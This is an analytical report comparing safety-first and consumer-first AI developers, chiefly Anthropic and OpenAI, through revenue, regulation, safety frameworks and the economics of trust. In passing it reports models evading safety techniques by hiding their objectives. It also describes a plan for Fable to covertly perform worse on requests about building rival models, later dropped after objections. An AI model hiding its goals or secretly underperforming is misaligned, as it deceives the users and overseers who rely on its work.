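# Safety-first and consumer-first AI developers: how each position shapes the risks a company prioritises

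## The two positions and where the main developers stand

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may present themselves as safety-first or consumer-first. A safety-first company emphasises the dangers of the technology and its own care about them, while a consumer-first company emphasises useful products for a mass public and says little about catastrophe. The usual examples are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has warned since its founding that AI could go disastrously wrong, and OpenAI, whose chatbot ChatGPT has more than a billion users. Neither company fits its category perfectly, since OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory worried about much the same dangers, and Anthropic sells chatbot subscriptions to the public.

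The difference between the safety-first and consumer-first positions may greatly affect which risks a company prioritises, or hardly at all. Companies have to divide staff, money and computing power among many possible harms, and a company that has told the public it exists to prevent catastrophe may divide them differently from one that has promised every household a helpful assistant. It may also attract different lawsuits and political enemies. Alternatively, the presentation may be mostly marketing, while competition and the people who fund the company determine what it does. To distinguish these possibilities, this section uses "positioning" to mean how a company presents itself to customers, investors, staff, regulators and the public, as distinct from what it does.

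### What a frontier developer sells, and to whom

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A model is a very large file of numbers that runs on specialised chips and turns a typed request into text, computer code or, increasingly, a series of actions on a computer. Computing is the main expense. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, over half of its operating costs. The figures come from the company's prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public.

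Developers earn money in several ways. Businesses connect their own programs to the model and pay by the amount of text it reads and writes. Individuals and offices pay a flat monthly fee for an application. Some developers also sell advertising. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) lists Anthropic's products: a platform on which other companies build their own products; two agents (systems that carry out jobs of many steps by themselves), Claude Code for writing software and Claude Cowork for office work; and the chat application Claude.ai, which the company began merging with Cowork in September 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Anthropic has never sold an advertisement and gives no sign in its prospectus that it intends to.

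OpenAI's range is wider and looks more scattered. The French technology writer Krim (2026), in *Le jour où OpenAI et Anthropic ont divergé*, lists shopping, hardware, a cheap subscription, a social network for video, a web browser and advertising, and he likens OpenAI to Facebook and Anthropic to Apple. His count of 44 features weakens that contrast somewhat. OpenAI was first with 14 of the 18 features that date from before 2025, but with only 14 of the 26 since then, and Anthropic was first with the other 12. The two companies now sell many of the same things, and their ranges differ mainly in advertising and shopping.

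An enterprise customer is a business or public body that buys AI under contract. An individual user subscribes or, far more often, pays nothing. Both may well be using the same underlying model, in which case any behaviour the model learns in training, good or bad, affects a bank's staff as well as a teenager using the chat application, while an age check in that application affects only the teenager.

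### Catastrophic risk and consumer harm

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death or comparable damage, through misuse or loss of human control. In the standard example of misuse, someone without the training to make a biological weapon gets the missing steps from a model, and the disease spreads to people who have never used the model. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it.

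Consumer harm is injury to a product's individual users, such as encouraged self-harm, delusion, dependence, bad advice or loss of privacy. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters. His mother sued the company that October.

A company that wants to reduce consumer harm can count complaints, medical records, court filings and conversations that went wrong, then change the product and see whether the count falls. Nobody can do this for an AI-made pandemic, because there has not been one. Developers instead estimate the risk from tests, such as asking a model under controlled conditions for help with the hard steps of making a pathogen. If they take a precaution and no disaster follows, they still cannot tell whether the precaution worked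 or was never necessary. An injured user can also stop using the product, complain or sue, while most victims of a catastrophe would be bystanders who were never customers.

Many harms, including cybercrime, fraud and job losses, fit neither definition, and a company can neglect them from either position. For example, Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that Anthropic's investigators caught Chinese hackers using Claude to break into critical infrastructure networks in Vietnam. The victims were not Claude users, and a break-in of that kind falls well short of mass death.

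### From one laboratory to two companies

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit. They wanted to develop AI for the benefit of humanity without having to earn a return for investors, and they warned that the technology could do great damage if it was badly designed or in the wrong hands. In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

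Donations did not cover OpenAI's computing costs, so in March 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investment and pay out limited profits. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3.

Seven employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, then left and founded Anthropic in 2021. (Kahn dates the founding to 2020, and the departures did begin that December.) Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei. Kahn says the founders thought OpenAI was putting too much weight on products. These explanations are compatible, but it is hard to say how much each counted because the only evidence is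 the participants' recollections.

Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, Nolan writes, and it had no real business plan. "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money," Dario Amodei told Kahn. By the summer of 2022 Anthropic had an early version of Claude, which it says it held back partly for fear of starting a race.

OpenAI started the race anyway when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. Four years later the chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to 爱范儿's *ChatGPT四岁了，OpenAI却迎来最糟糕的一年* (2026), a Chinese retrospective on the anniversary. Anthropic made its first commercial sales in 2023, with revenue of $41 million that year. Its revenue rose to $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Rijo's reading of the prospectus.

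From then on, each company faced expectations from a different group. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users who wanted a quick, pleasant and cheap assistant. Anthropic's early staff came mostly from the AI safety community, many of them from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good and that came to rank AI among the most serious neglected risks. These groups shaped the difference in the companies' positioning at least as much as the founding documents did, which are fairly similar.

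### The definitions

A company's positioning is safety-first if it centres on the dangers of advanced AI and the company's care about them. It is consumer-first if it centres on useful products for the general public and says little about catastrophe. The best evidence of what a company's positioning centres on is what the company leads with when it could have chosen any subject, such as at a launch event, in an open letter from the chief executive or in a speech to customers. Statements that the law more or less requires are weaker evidence.

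Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 provides evidence of both sorts. In its prospectus, the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, read this as a sign that the company wants every investor to know about the danger. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, came to nearly the opposite view. He wrote that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of keeping AI to its makers' intentions as fairly ordinary engineering, and tries to sound like a normal company. Both readings can be right, because Fried's is about whether the warning is there and Mowshowitz's is about how much space it gets. But a prospectus is weak evidence for either view, because investors who lose money may sue over a risk that the company left out,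 so every issuer lists all the risks its lawyers can think of. Daniela Amodei's speech at the stock exchange on the day of the listing is better evidence. She was not obliged to talk about safety there, and according to Nolan she stressed that the company's "safety-first" culture set it apart from other technology companies.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company has also tried to create a "race to the top". The idea is that a developer which succeeds while being careful pushes its rivals to be careful too, which makes commercial success part of the safety plan.

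A company can hold both positions or neither. It can sell to businesses instead of consumers without discussing catastrophic risk, as software vendors have done for decades. People tend to equate "safety-first" with "business-first" because Anthropic is both. A company can also promote a consumer product while warning about catastrophic risk. In May 2023, when ChatGPT was six months old and growing fast, Altman signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei also signed it, as did Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind.

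### Message, money, regulation and practice

The labels are commonly used to cover four separate things: what a company says in public, who pays it, what it wants from lawmakers, and what it does about safety. These sometimes align, but there are enough exceptions that inferring one from another needs checking in each case. For example, a company that warns of catastrophe may not want strict laws or test its models more carefully than others do.

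Anthropic gave much the same warnings in the first half of 2026, when it took in $16.3 billion, as it did when it had no revenue. By then, the people paying for the company had changed from investors with an interest in its mission to thousands of businesses that wanted software written. OpenAI's business sales doubled within a single quarter of 2026, while ChatGPT remained what most people knew the company for.

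Developers' views on regulation have changed just as freely. In May 2023 Altman asked a United States Senate committee for an agency that would license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI was selling a mass-market chatbot at the time of both hearings, and had written more about catastrophic risk by the second. Developers also disagreed over SB 1047, a California bill that would have made frontier developers liable for some catastrophic harms. In August 2024, when the bill was close to passing the legislature, OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic, after winning amendments, wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk, who had founded xAI the year before, supported the bill more plainly than Anthropic did, though xAI had published no safety policy of its own. The governor vetoed the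 bill. In 2025 California passed a milder law requiring developers to disclose how they guard against catastrophe. Anthropic endorsed it, which displeased the White House, as Kahn reports.

Practice matters most of the four and is the hardest to observe. It includes how many people work on safety, which tests they run, how much computing they get, and whether a bad result ever delays a product. Outsiders see little of this, but they can see whether a company has a frontier safety framework, a published policy saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google, Microsoft and Meta also have them, so companies with very different messages have made similar-sounding written commitments. But a framework is only a promise about practice, so it belongs somewhere between what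 a company says and what it does.

A strong public message about safety does not guarantee safe conduct either, and some of the sharpest doubts about Anthropic come from people who share its fears. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, joined more than a hundred protesters outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. The protesters object that the company is building the technology it warns about, and in particular that it wants AI systems to help build more powerful ones. Anthropic replies with its race-to-the-top argument. Neither argument is much evidence of whether Anthropic tests its models better or worse than OpenAI does, since a person could think Anthropic is the most careful developer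 and still think it should stop.

### Who pays OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the growth to new models, price cuts and agents for office work. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, said that businesses and consumers now each bring in half of revenue. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), published by the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that business revenue doubled from the previous quarter and consumer revenue grew by 20%. Those growth rates imply second-quarter revenue of roughly $2.5 billion from businesses and $4.2 billion from consumers. These add up to about $6.7 billion, which matches OpenAI's total for that quarter and gives some support to the figures. The consumer share therefore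 fell from about 62% to 50% in one quarter, and OpenAI, usually treated as the consumer company, now earns about as much from businesses.

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million of them pay, according to OpenAI figures reported in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In February 2026 it had 900 million weekly users and 50 million individual subscribers. More than nine in ten users pay nothing, and investors still cover a lot of the cost of serving them. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in January, 爱范儿 reports. Advertising is the obvious other source of money, and it brings in more when people come back more often.

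Anthropic's prospectus gives several figures that help estimate its consumer revenue but don't state it directly. Franzen notes that usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026. This figure doesn't separate consumers from businesses, since it includes hobbyists who pay by usage and excludes law firms that pay a fixed price per employee. If the remaining 20% comes from subscriptions, then subscriptions, including those bought by businesses, brought in about $3.3 billion in six months, and individual consumers can hardly account for more than that. By comparison, OpenAI took about $5 billion from consumers in three months.

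Other figures support this. Fried reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that nearly half of its first-half revenue came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where businesses buy computing services. 杨 puts nine-month revenue at $33.2 billion, so the five largest customers paid roughly $8 billion. According to Franzen, more than 1,900 customers spent at least $1 million each in the year to September. More than 11,900 spent at least $100,000. Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* uses the prospectus's terms to describe this larger group as organisations and "prosumers", individuals who buy on a professional scale.

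Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, but part of that gap comes from different accounting methods. Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some of those channels, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains. The difference matters because much of Anthropic's business passes through cloud marketplaces. Customer counts avoid this problem. Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to data from the corporate-card company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), though this was before the quarter in which OpenAI's business sales doubled.

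Anthropic has a consumer business, though 杨 repeats the common belief that it does not. Individuals can subscribe to Claude, and the consumer app's popularity jumped in March 2026. Kahn reported that news accounts put the number of individual users in the tens of millions at the end of 2025, though Anthropic had not disclosed a figure and said that most of these people used Claude for work. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Google's Gemini.

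### Placing the companies

The table applies the definitions to eight companies. The last column covers only how each company positions itself, and the earlier columns show how often other facts about the companies don't match that positioning.

| Company | Public message | Who uses or pays | Regulation and safety practice | Positioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Danger and care, since 2021 | Mainly businesses; tens of millions of individuals (late 2025) | First safety framework, September 2023; backed California's disclosure law, 2025 | Safety-first |
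| OpenAI | Safety charter, April 2018; ChatGPT, November 2022 | 1.2 billion weekly users; half of revenue from business (third quarter of 2026) | Own framework, December 2023; sought licensing in 2023, opposed prior approval in 2025 | Consumer-first, formerly mixed |
| Google | AI as a helper in search, phones and office software | Advertisers, consumers, cloud customers | Framework, May 2024 | Consumer-first, with safety-minded researchers |
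| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone, July 2025 | Advertisers | Framework, February 2025; refused to sign the EU's code of practice, July 2025 | Consumer-first |
| xAI | Musk's warnings; a stated aim, in July 2023, of understanding the universe | Subscribers to its chatbot Grok and to the social network X | Musk backed SB 1047, August 2024; full framework, August 2025 | Neither, consistently |
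| Microsoft | A workplace assistant; "humanist superintelligence", November 2025 | Mainly businesses | Framework, February 2025 | Neither; business-first |
| Character.AI | Entertainment and company, open to the public since September 2022 | Individuals, many of them young | Barred under-18s from open-ended chat, November 2025 | Consumer-first, but not a frontier developer |
| Safe Superintelligence | One goal and one product, June 2024 | Investors | No product for outsiders to test | Safety-first |

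OpenAI is hard to classify because no single label fits its whole history. In 2018 it was safety-first by any reading. In 2023 it sent both safety-first and consumer-first messages. By late 2025, as Kahn describes, it was releasing a viral video app and a checkout button, and "consumer-first" fairly described its main emphasis, although it still had a charter and a framework. If business sales keep growing as they did in the summer of 2026, the description may need to change again. Anyone who uses a label to explain one of OpenAI's decisions should check that it fits the period in which the decision was made.

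Google is hard to classify for a different reason. Hassabis has talked about the dangers of AI for longer than Anthropic has existed, but he runs one part of a company that makes most of its money from advertising and reaches the public through search. A company that large can hold both positions in different divisions, but its customers encounter the consumer-first one. Meta is easier to classify. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presents advanced AI as something for each person to use for their own ends, and advertising brings in nearly all the company's revenue.

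Microsoft shows why business-first should be distinguished from safety-first. It invested early in OpenAI, but according to Kahn it now also uses Claude for spreadsheets and presentations in its office software, after finding that Claude handled them better. It has also invested in Anthropic and, like Amazon and Google, is its supplier, reseller and competitor, so it can profit from both positions without holding either.

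At xAI, the public warnings about AI come more from Elon Musk than from the company, and its products barely reflect them. Musk signed a public letter in March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he founded xAI the same year. In July 2025 the company added animated companions to Grok, including a flirtatious one, a month before it published its full safety framework.

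Character.AI and Safe Superintelligence lie at the far ends, so both are of limited use as tests. Character.AI largely stopped training large models of its own after its founders returned to Google in 2024, so questions about bioweapons hardly arise for it, and nearly all of its safety problem is consumer harm. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues on the promise that it would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. It has no users, so it cannot cause consumer harm, but outsiders cannot check whether it is as careful as it says.

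Anthropic's safety-first label is the least disputed, and its legal structure, described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is meant to hold the company to it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. The seven founders together hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

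This may not tie the company firmly to its message. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its own commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by the original non-profit, so the two rivals have the same corporate form. The trust is more distinctive, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them.

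## The business case for putting safety first

Anthropic's commercial argument for safety is that businesses want reliable AI but cannot fully check how safe a model is, so they rely on the developer's reputation. On this view, a reputation for safety wins customers and makes safety work profitable, and rivals copy the work to avoid losing business. Each step is partly true, but the argument is much stronger for failures that customers notice than for the catastrophes Anthropic warns about.

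### What businesses pay for

Dario Amodei told Kahn that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety research and the models businesses want to buy. One example is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions. This resistance helps prevent a stranger from tricking a bank's chatbot into revealing company secrets, as well as a terrorist from tricking Claude into explaining how to make a bioweapon. Classifiers, separate AI models that screen what users type and what Claude replies, can help with both. Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at Salesforce, said that its customers in finance and health care had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Salesforce is a partner and has some reason to praise Claude, but this is still better evidence than Anthropic's own account of why people buy from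 it.

Amodei also argues that selling to businesses gives a developer better incentives. He says consumer companies tend to end up selling advertising, so they gain from making their products addictive. A law firm that pays for Claude gains nothing when its staff chat with it for longer. But most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much its customers use its models, so it earns more when they hand more work to agents and supervise them less. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, warns that failures could do more damage as agents gain autonomy and access to real systems.

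One objection is that businesses buy Claude because it is good at their work, and would buy it from a careless company too. The design-software company Figma told Kahn that it chose Claude for one product because Claude wrote better code, and it kept using OpenAI and Google models for others. The drug company Novo Nordisk tried many models before building a system around Claude that compiles a clinical trial report in 10 to 15 minutes instead of 12 to 15 weeks. Neither company mentioned safety. Price also matters. An IBM executive said that a coding tool IBM was developing would probably have cost too much if it had used only Claude, and by June 2026 Axios was reporting a wider backlash against AI bills.

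Anthropic replies that safety and performance are almost the same thing. Kate Jensen, who heads its Americas business, said that customers want to know whether the model does what they asked. This is true of many customers, but it makes the definition of safety very broad, because it includes reliability. When Anthropic let Claude run the vending machines in its San Francisco office, Claude gave all the staff a 25% discount and told them to pay into an account that did not exist. These mistakes made it unreliable but hardly dangerous. A reliable model can also be very dangerous, for example if it follows a terrorist's instructions perfectly.

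Customers can also dislike safety measures. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considered slow by its standards. He attributed the slowdown partly to disappointing models and stronger competition, and partly to Anthropic's policy of keeping data from users of its Fable model for 30 days, which the company says helps it catch jailbreaks. Many businesses have strict rules about where their data goes, so this safety measure made the model harder to sell. It is hard to separate these causes with one quarter of data, but the episode counts against any simple claim that more safety means more revenue.

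### Why buyers can't check

Economists have studied markets like this since George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*. In Akerlof's model, sellers know how good their cars are but buyers don't. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Buyers value every car more than its owner does, so every car should sell. But at a price p (no higher than 2), only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth only 0.75p to a buyer, so buyers won't pay p. This is true at every price, so nobody trades.

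Customers can see much of what they are buying from an AI developer, but they may not be able to see how careful the developer has been about safety. If they can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, they will pay both the same, and the careful one will earn nothing extra for the money it spent on safety.

In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term "credence qualities" for qualities that a buyer cannot judge even after using the product. Their example was an operation to remove an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so the patient can't tell whether the surgeon was right to operate. Economists now call products with such qualities credence goods. Programmers can judge an AI model's coding ability because they find out quickly whether its code runs. Protection against catastrophe is much closer to a credence quality,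 since the absence of a disaster doesn't show that the safeguards worked.

Businesses can run their own tests, and Kahn notes that independent public benchmarks support Claude's reputation for security. Such tests can measure how easily known jailbreaks work on a model, but they are less useful for the worst risks, which even the seller has trouble measuring. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, though it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

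*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. The company warned that its ability to measure how well the models follow human intentions "may decline as a result". The developer may therefore not have the proof of safety that a customer wants.

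### Reputation as a substitute

When buyers can't inspect quality, they look for signals of it. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory, a signal is informative only if it is harder for a bad seller to send than for a good one. Most statements about AI safety don't meet this condition, because any company can announce that it cares, and a policy document is easy to write if nobody checks whether the company follows it.

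Some of Anthropic's signals have seemed to involve more sacrifice. *Two Anthropics*, an essay on the company as an investment, describes how OpenAI's board, after dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023, offered Amodei the job and proposed a merger. Amodei turned down both, which the essay treats as the greatest sacrifice he could have made to show his sincerity. That seems too strong. A founder who cared only about money might also have refused if he expected his own company to do well, and Anthropic has done extremely well since.

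Independent checking would be better than reputation, but there is little of it. Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months assessing how dangerous its models are overall. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, welcome the reports and note that no other frontier developer explains its decisions in such a structured way. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to black out. The policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic says this is because there are no well-established organisations to do it. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create some by promising to use them.

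On the cover of its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that its legal structure is consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. Rolfes told Morningstar before the filing that safety was central to the company's brand and that rogue models could damage the trust of business customers. Neither statement shows how many customers chose Claude because of safety. Anthropic also concedes in the prospectus that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got round them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

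### When neglect pays

A simple calculation shows when the fear of losing customers is enough to keep a developer careful. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose a developer has promised some safety work, and skipping it would save an amount c. There is a probability d that customers find out, in which case they take away business worth L. The expected loss is d × L, so neglect pays when

c > d × L.

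Suppose the promised safety work costs $100 million (c) and a company caught skipping it would lose $2 billion (L). If the chance of detection is 3%, the expected loss is $60 million, so the company saves money by skipping the work. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $200 million, so keeping the promise is cheaper. The two choices break even when the chance of detection is c/L, or 5%.

A safety-first reputation should increase L. If customers chose a developer for safety, the same lapse might cost it $5 billion instead of $2 billion, and the break-even chance of detection would fall to 2%. The company would then do the work even if the chance of detection were only 3%, without needing to be especially virtuous. This is probably the best commercial argument for a safety-first position, because a promise made for marketing reasons can change what the company does later.

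L could be large, since business customers tend to spend more each year. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's existing customers increase their spending by 40% a year, which PitchBook considers conservative. At that rate, a customer who pays $1 million this year would pay about $4.4 million over three years, all of which Anthropic would lose if the customer left now. But Rolfes says that Anthropic also needs to become so embedded in its customers' work that switching would be almost impossible. If it succeeds, many of them would stay after a lapse, and L would shrink again.

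Customers are much more likely to detect some safety failures than others. They notice within hours if an agent deletes their files, and they may learn of a data leak within months. Hardly any of them would ever notice a weak safeguard against biological weapons, because they have no reason to test it. Since customers reward the safety they can observe, a developer that responded only to them would spend heavily on the first two problems and might neglect the third.

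A company can't lose more than it is worth, so its financial incentive to prevent a disaster doesn't reflect any damage beyond that amount. Anthropic was worth $965 billion at the funding round Morningstar cites, and a pandemic could easily cost the world more. Insurance would normally help, since insurers charge careless clients more, but Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Anthropic's prospectus is similarly limited to harm to shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to everyone else.

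One reply to this is that protection against catastrophe can be a by-product of what customers want, as with classifiers that stop many kinds of jailbreak. This benefit doesn't extend to measures with no commercial use, such as removing papers on dangerous viruses from the training data. The other reply is that employees can do the detecting instead of customers. Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously, and those with ordinary clearance see the Risk Reports without redactions. Thousands of employees, many of whom joined because they were worried about AI, could make detection much more likely.

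A purely commercial explanation doesn't fit Anthropic's priorities very well either. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, criticises the company for focusing too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors. A company that cared only about visible failures would have the opposite fault. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and it says its own written policy pushed it to develop them. Customers seem to have had little to do with this. If Khlaaf is right about the company's priorities, they probably come from the beliefs of its founders and staff, which makes them less dependent on the market but more dependent on who runs the company.

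### Mythos, Fable and the charge of marketing

Companies that warn that their product is dangerously powerful also advertise its power. Critics have made this point about Anthropic for years, and 2026 provided a good test case. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public, mainly because it was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. In June, it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, to everyone.

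The sceptics rely largely on the order of events. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the supposedly dangerous model went to forty companies and then leaked. The essay adds that Anthropic dropped a binding safety commitment as its valuation rose from $183 billion to $380 billion, and that three days after moving to sell shares, it called for an option to slow AI development. The dates look bad, but they don't establish a motive, because the technology and the competition were changing just as fast as the valuation.

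In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson (2026), who writes the business newsletter *Stratechery*, sympathises with people who call the warnings scaremongering, but he was very impressed by Fable and accepts that the cautious release of Mythos may have been justified. He asks why Anthropic would release Fable at all if the underlying model was so dangerous, and why it would then resist a government order restricting access to both models. He attributes both decisions to Anthropic's economic interests, its need for data and its desire for power.

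Leading developers have lost tens of billions of dollars building models that cheaper competitors soon imitate. If models become interchangeable, most of the profit will go to whoever deals directly with the user. Anthropic therefore has a reason to move customers from other companies' software to its own applications. Thompson expects it to restrict outside access to its models over time and to give safety as the reason.

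When people work directly in Claude, Anthropic can use data about what they do to improve the product, which attracts more work. Thompson notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has urged companies to keep this kind of learning for themselves. Fable's 30-day data retention rule conflicts with that advice. Anthropic justifies the rule as protection against jailbreaks, and Thompson can imagine the company later deciding that safety also requires training on the data.

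Thompson bases his claim about power on a restriction on using Fable to build rival models. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable would deliberately perform worse on requests about developing frontier language models, and that users would not see when this happened. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers whose safeguards might not be as good. After objections, it changed the system so that Fable openly passes such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Thompson concludes from the original plan that Anthropic thinks nobody else should be making frontier models, and that its leaders effectively want power over everyone.

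Thompson thinks Anthropic's safety justifications work because the people there believe them. Researchers can build very powerful AI while thinking of themselves as the responsible ones, and each new policy also happens to be good for business. OpenAI, meanwhile, spent years divided over whether it was a research laboratory or a consumer company, and lost many of its best people to Anthropic. Thompson compares Anthropic to Apple, which has long presented self-interested decisions as good for its users and has often been right. He respects how well Anthropic's beliefs fit its interests, but he fears it more, because people who are sure of their good intentions can excuse almost anything. Reece (2026) quotes a related passage about a decision that Anthropic's supporters see as a regrettable safety measure. Thompson sees it as a decision to cut off competitors.

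The restriction on building rival models is his best evidence. Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competitors, so the safety measure enforced a commercial rule. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* cites informal estimates by Anthropic employees that Mythos made their own research about four times faster, and someone else's lower estimate of 1.55 times, so the advantage at stake was considerable. The secrecy was worse than the restriction, because businesses already have trouble judging what they are buying and Anthropic proposed to give some of them worse answers without telling them. It did at least describe the plan in public, which is how people came to object to it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* argues that one misplaced measure like this can do great damage to an otherwise thorough safety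 policy.

Thompson's claim about power goes further than the evidence. Anthropic said it was worried about developers with weaker safeguards, which does not mean it believes that it alone should build frontier models. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attributed that belief to Amodei in 2025, Amodei called it "an outrageous lie". Anthropic also gave up the secret restriction soon after people complained, which a company determined to control the industry would be unlikely to do.

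Several of Anthropic's decisions also cost it money. It kept Mythos from the general public for two months. The retention rule put off customers, though it may benefit the company later if Thompson is right about the data. The clearest case is Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* rejects the charge of hypocrisy because the company paid "a real and continuing price" that spring for a safety position. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

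So the warnings were probably not just advertising. Thompson is still right on a narrower point, though. When a decision serves both safety and profit, an outsider can't tell which one motivated the company. Cases where the two conflict are more informative, but so far there have been only a few.

### Whether rivals copied

The spread of frontier safety frameworks is the best evidence for the last step of the argument, the race to the top. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to its own within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted a framework since Anthropic published the first. Anthropic also says some companies have added bioweapons classifiers similar to the ones it uses.

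Commercial pressure probably didn't lead OpenAI to publish a similar framework in December 2023. Anthropic had made its first commercial sales only that year, so OpenAI was hardly losing customers to a safer rival. *Two Anthropics* suggests that large laboratories facing similar regulatory pressure may have developed similar policies in parallel. The companies were also getting the same advice. In 2023 ARC Evals, a non-profit testing group now called METR, was promoting policies of this kind to developers, and the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit that November.

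Governments influenced the later safety frameworks more directly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Meta and Microsoft published theirs that month. The promise was voluntary, but a deadline agreed with governments explains the timing much better than competition for customers does. Since then, California, New York and the European Union have begun to turn the practice into law.

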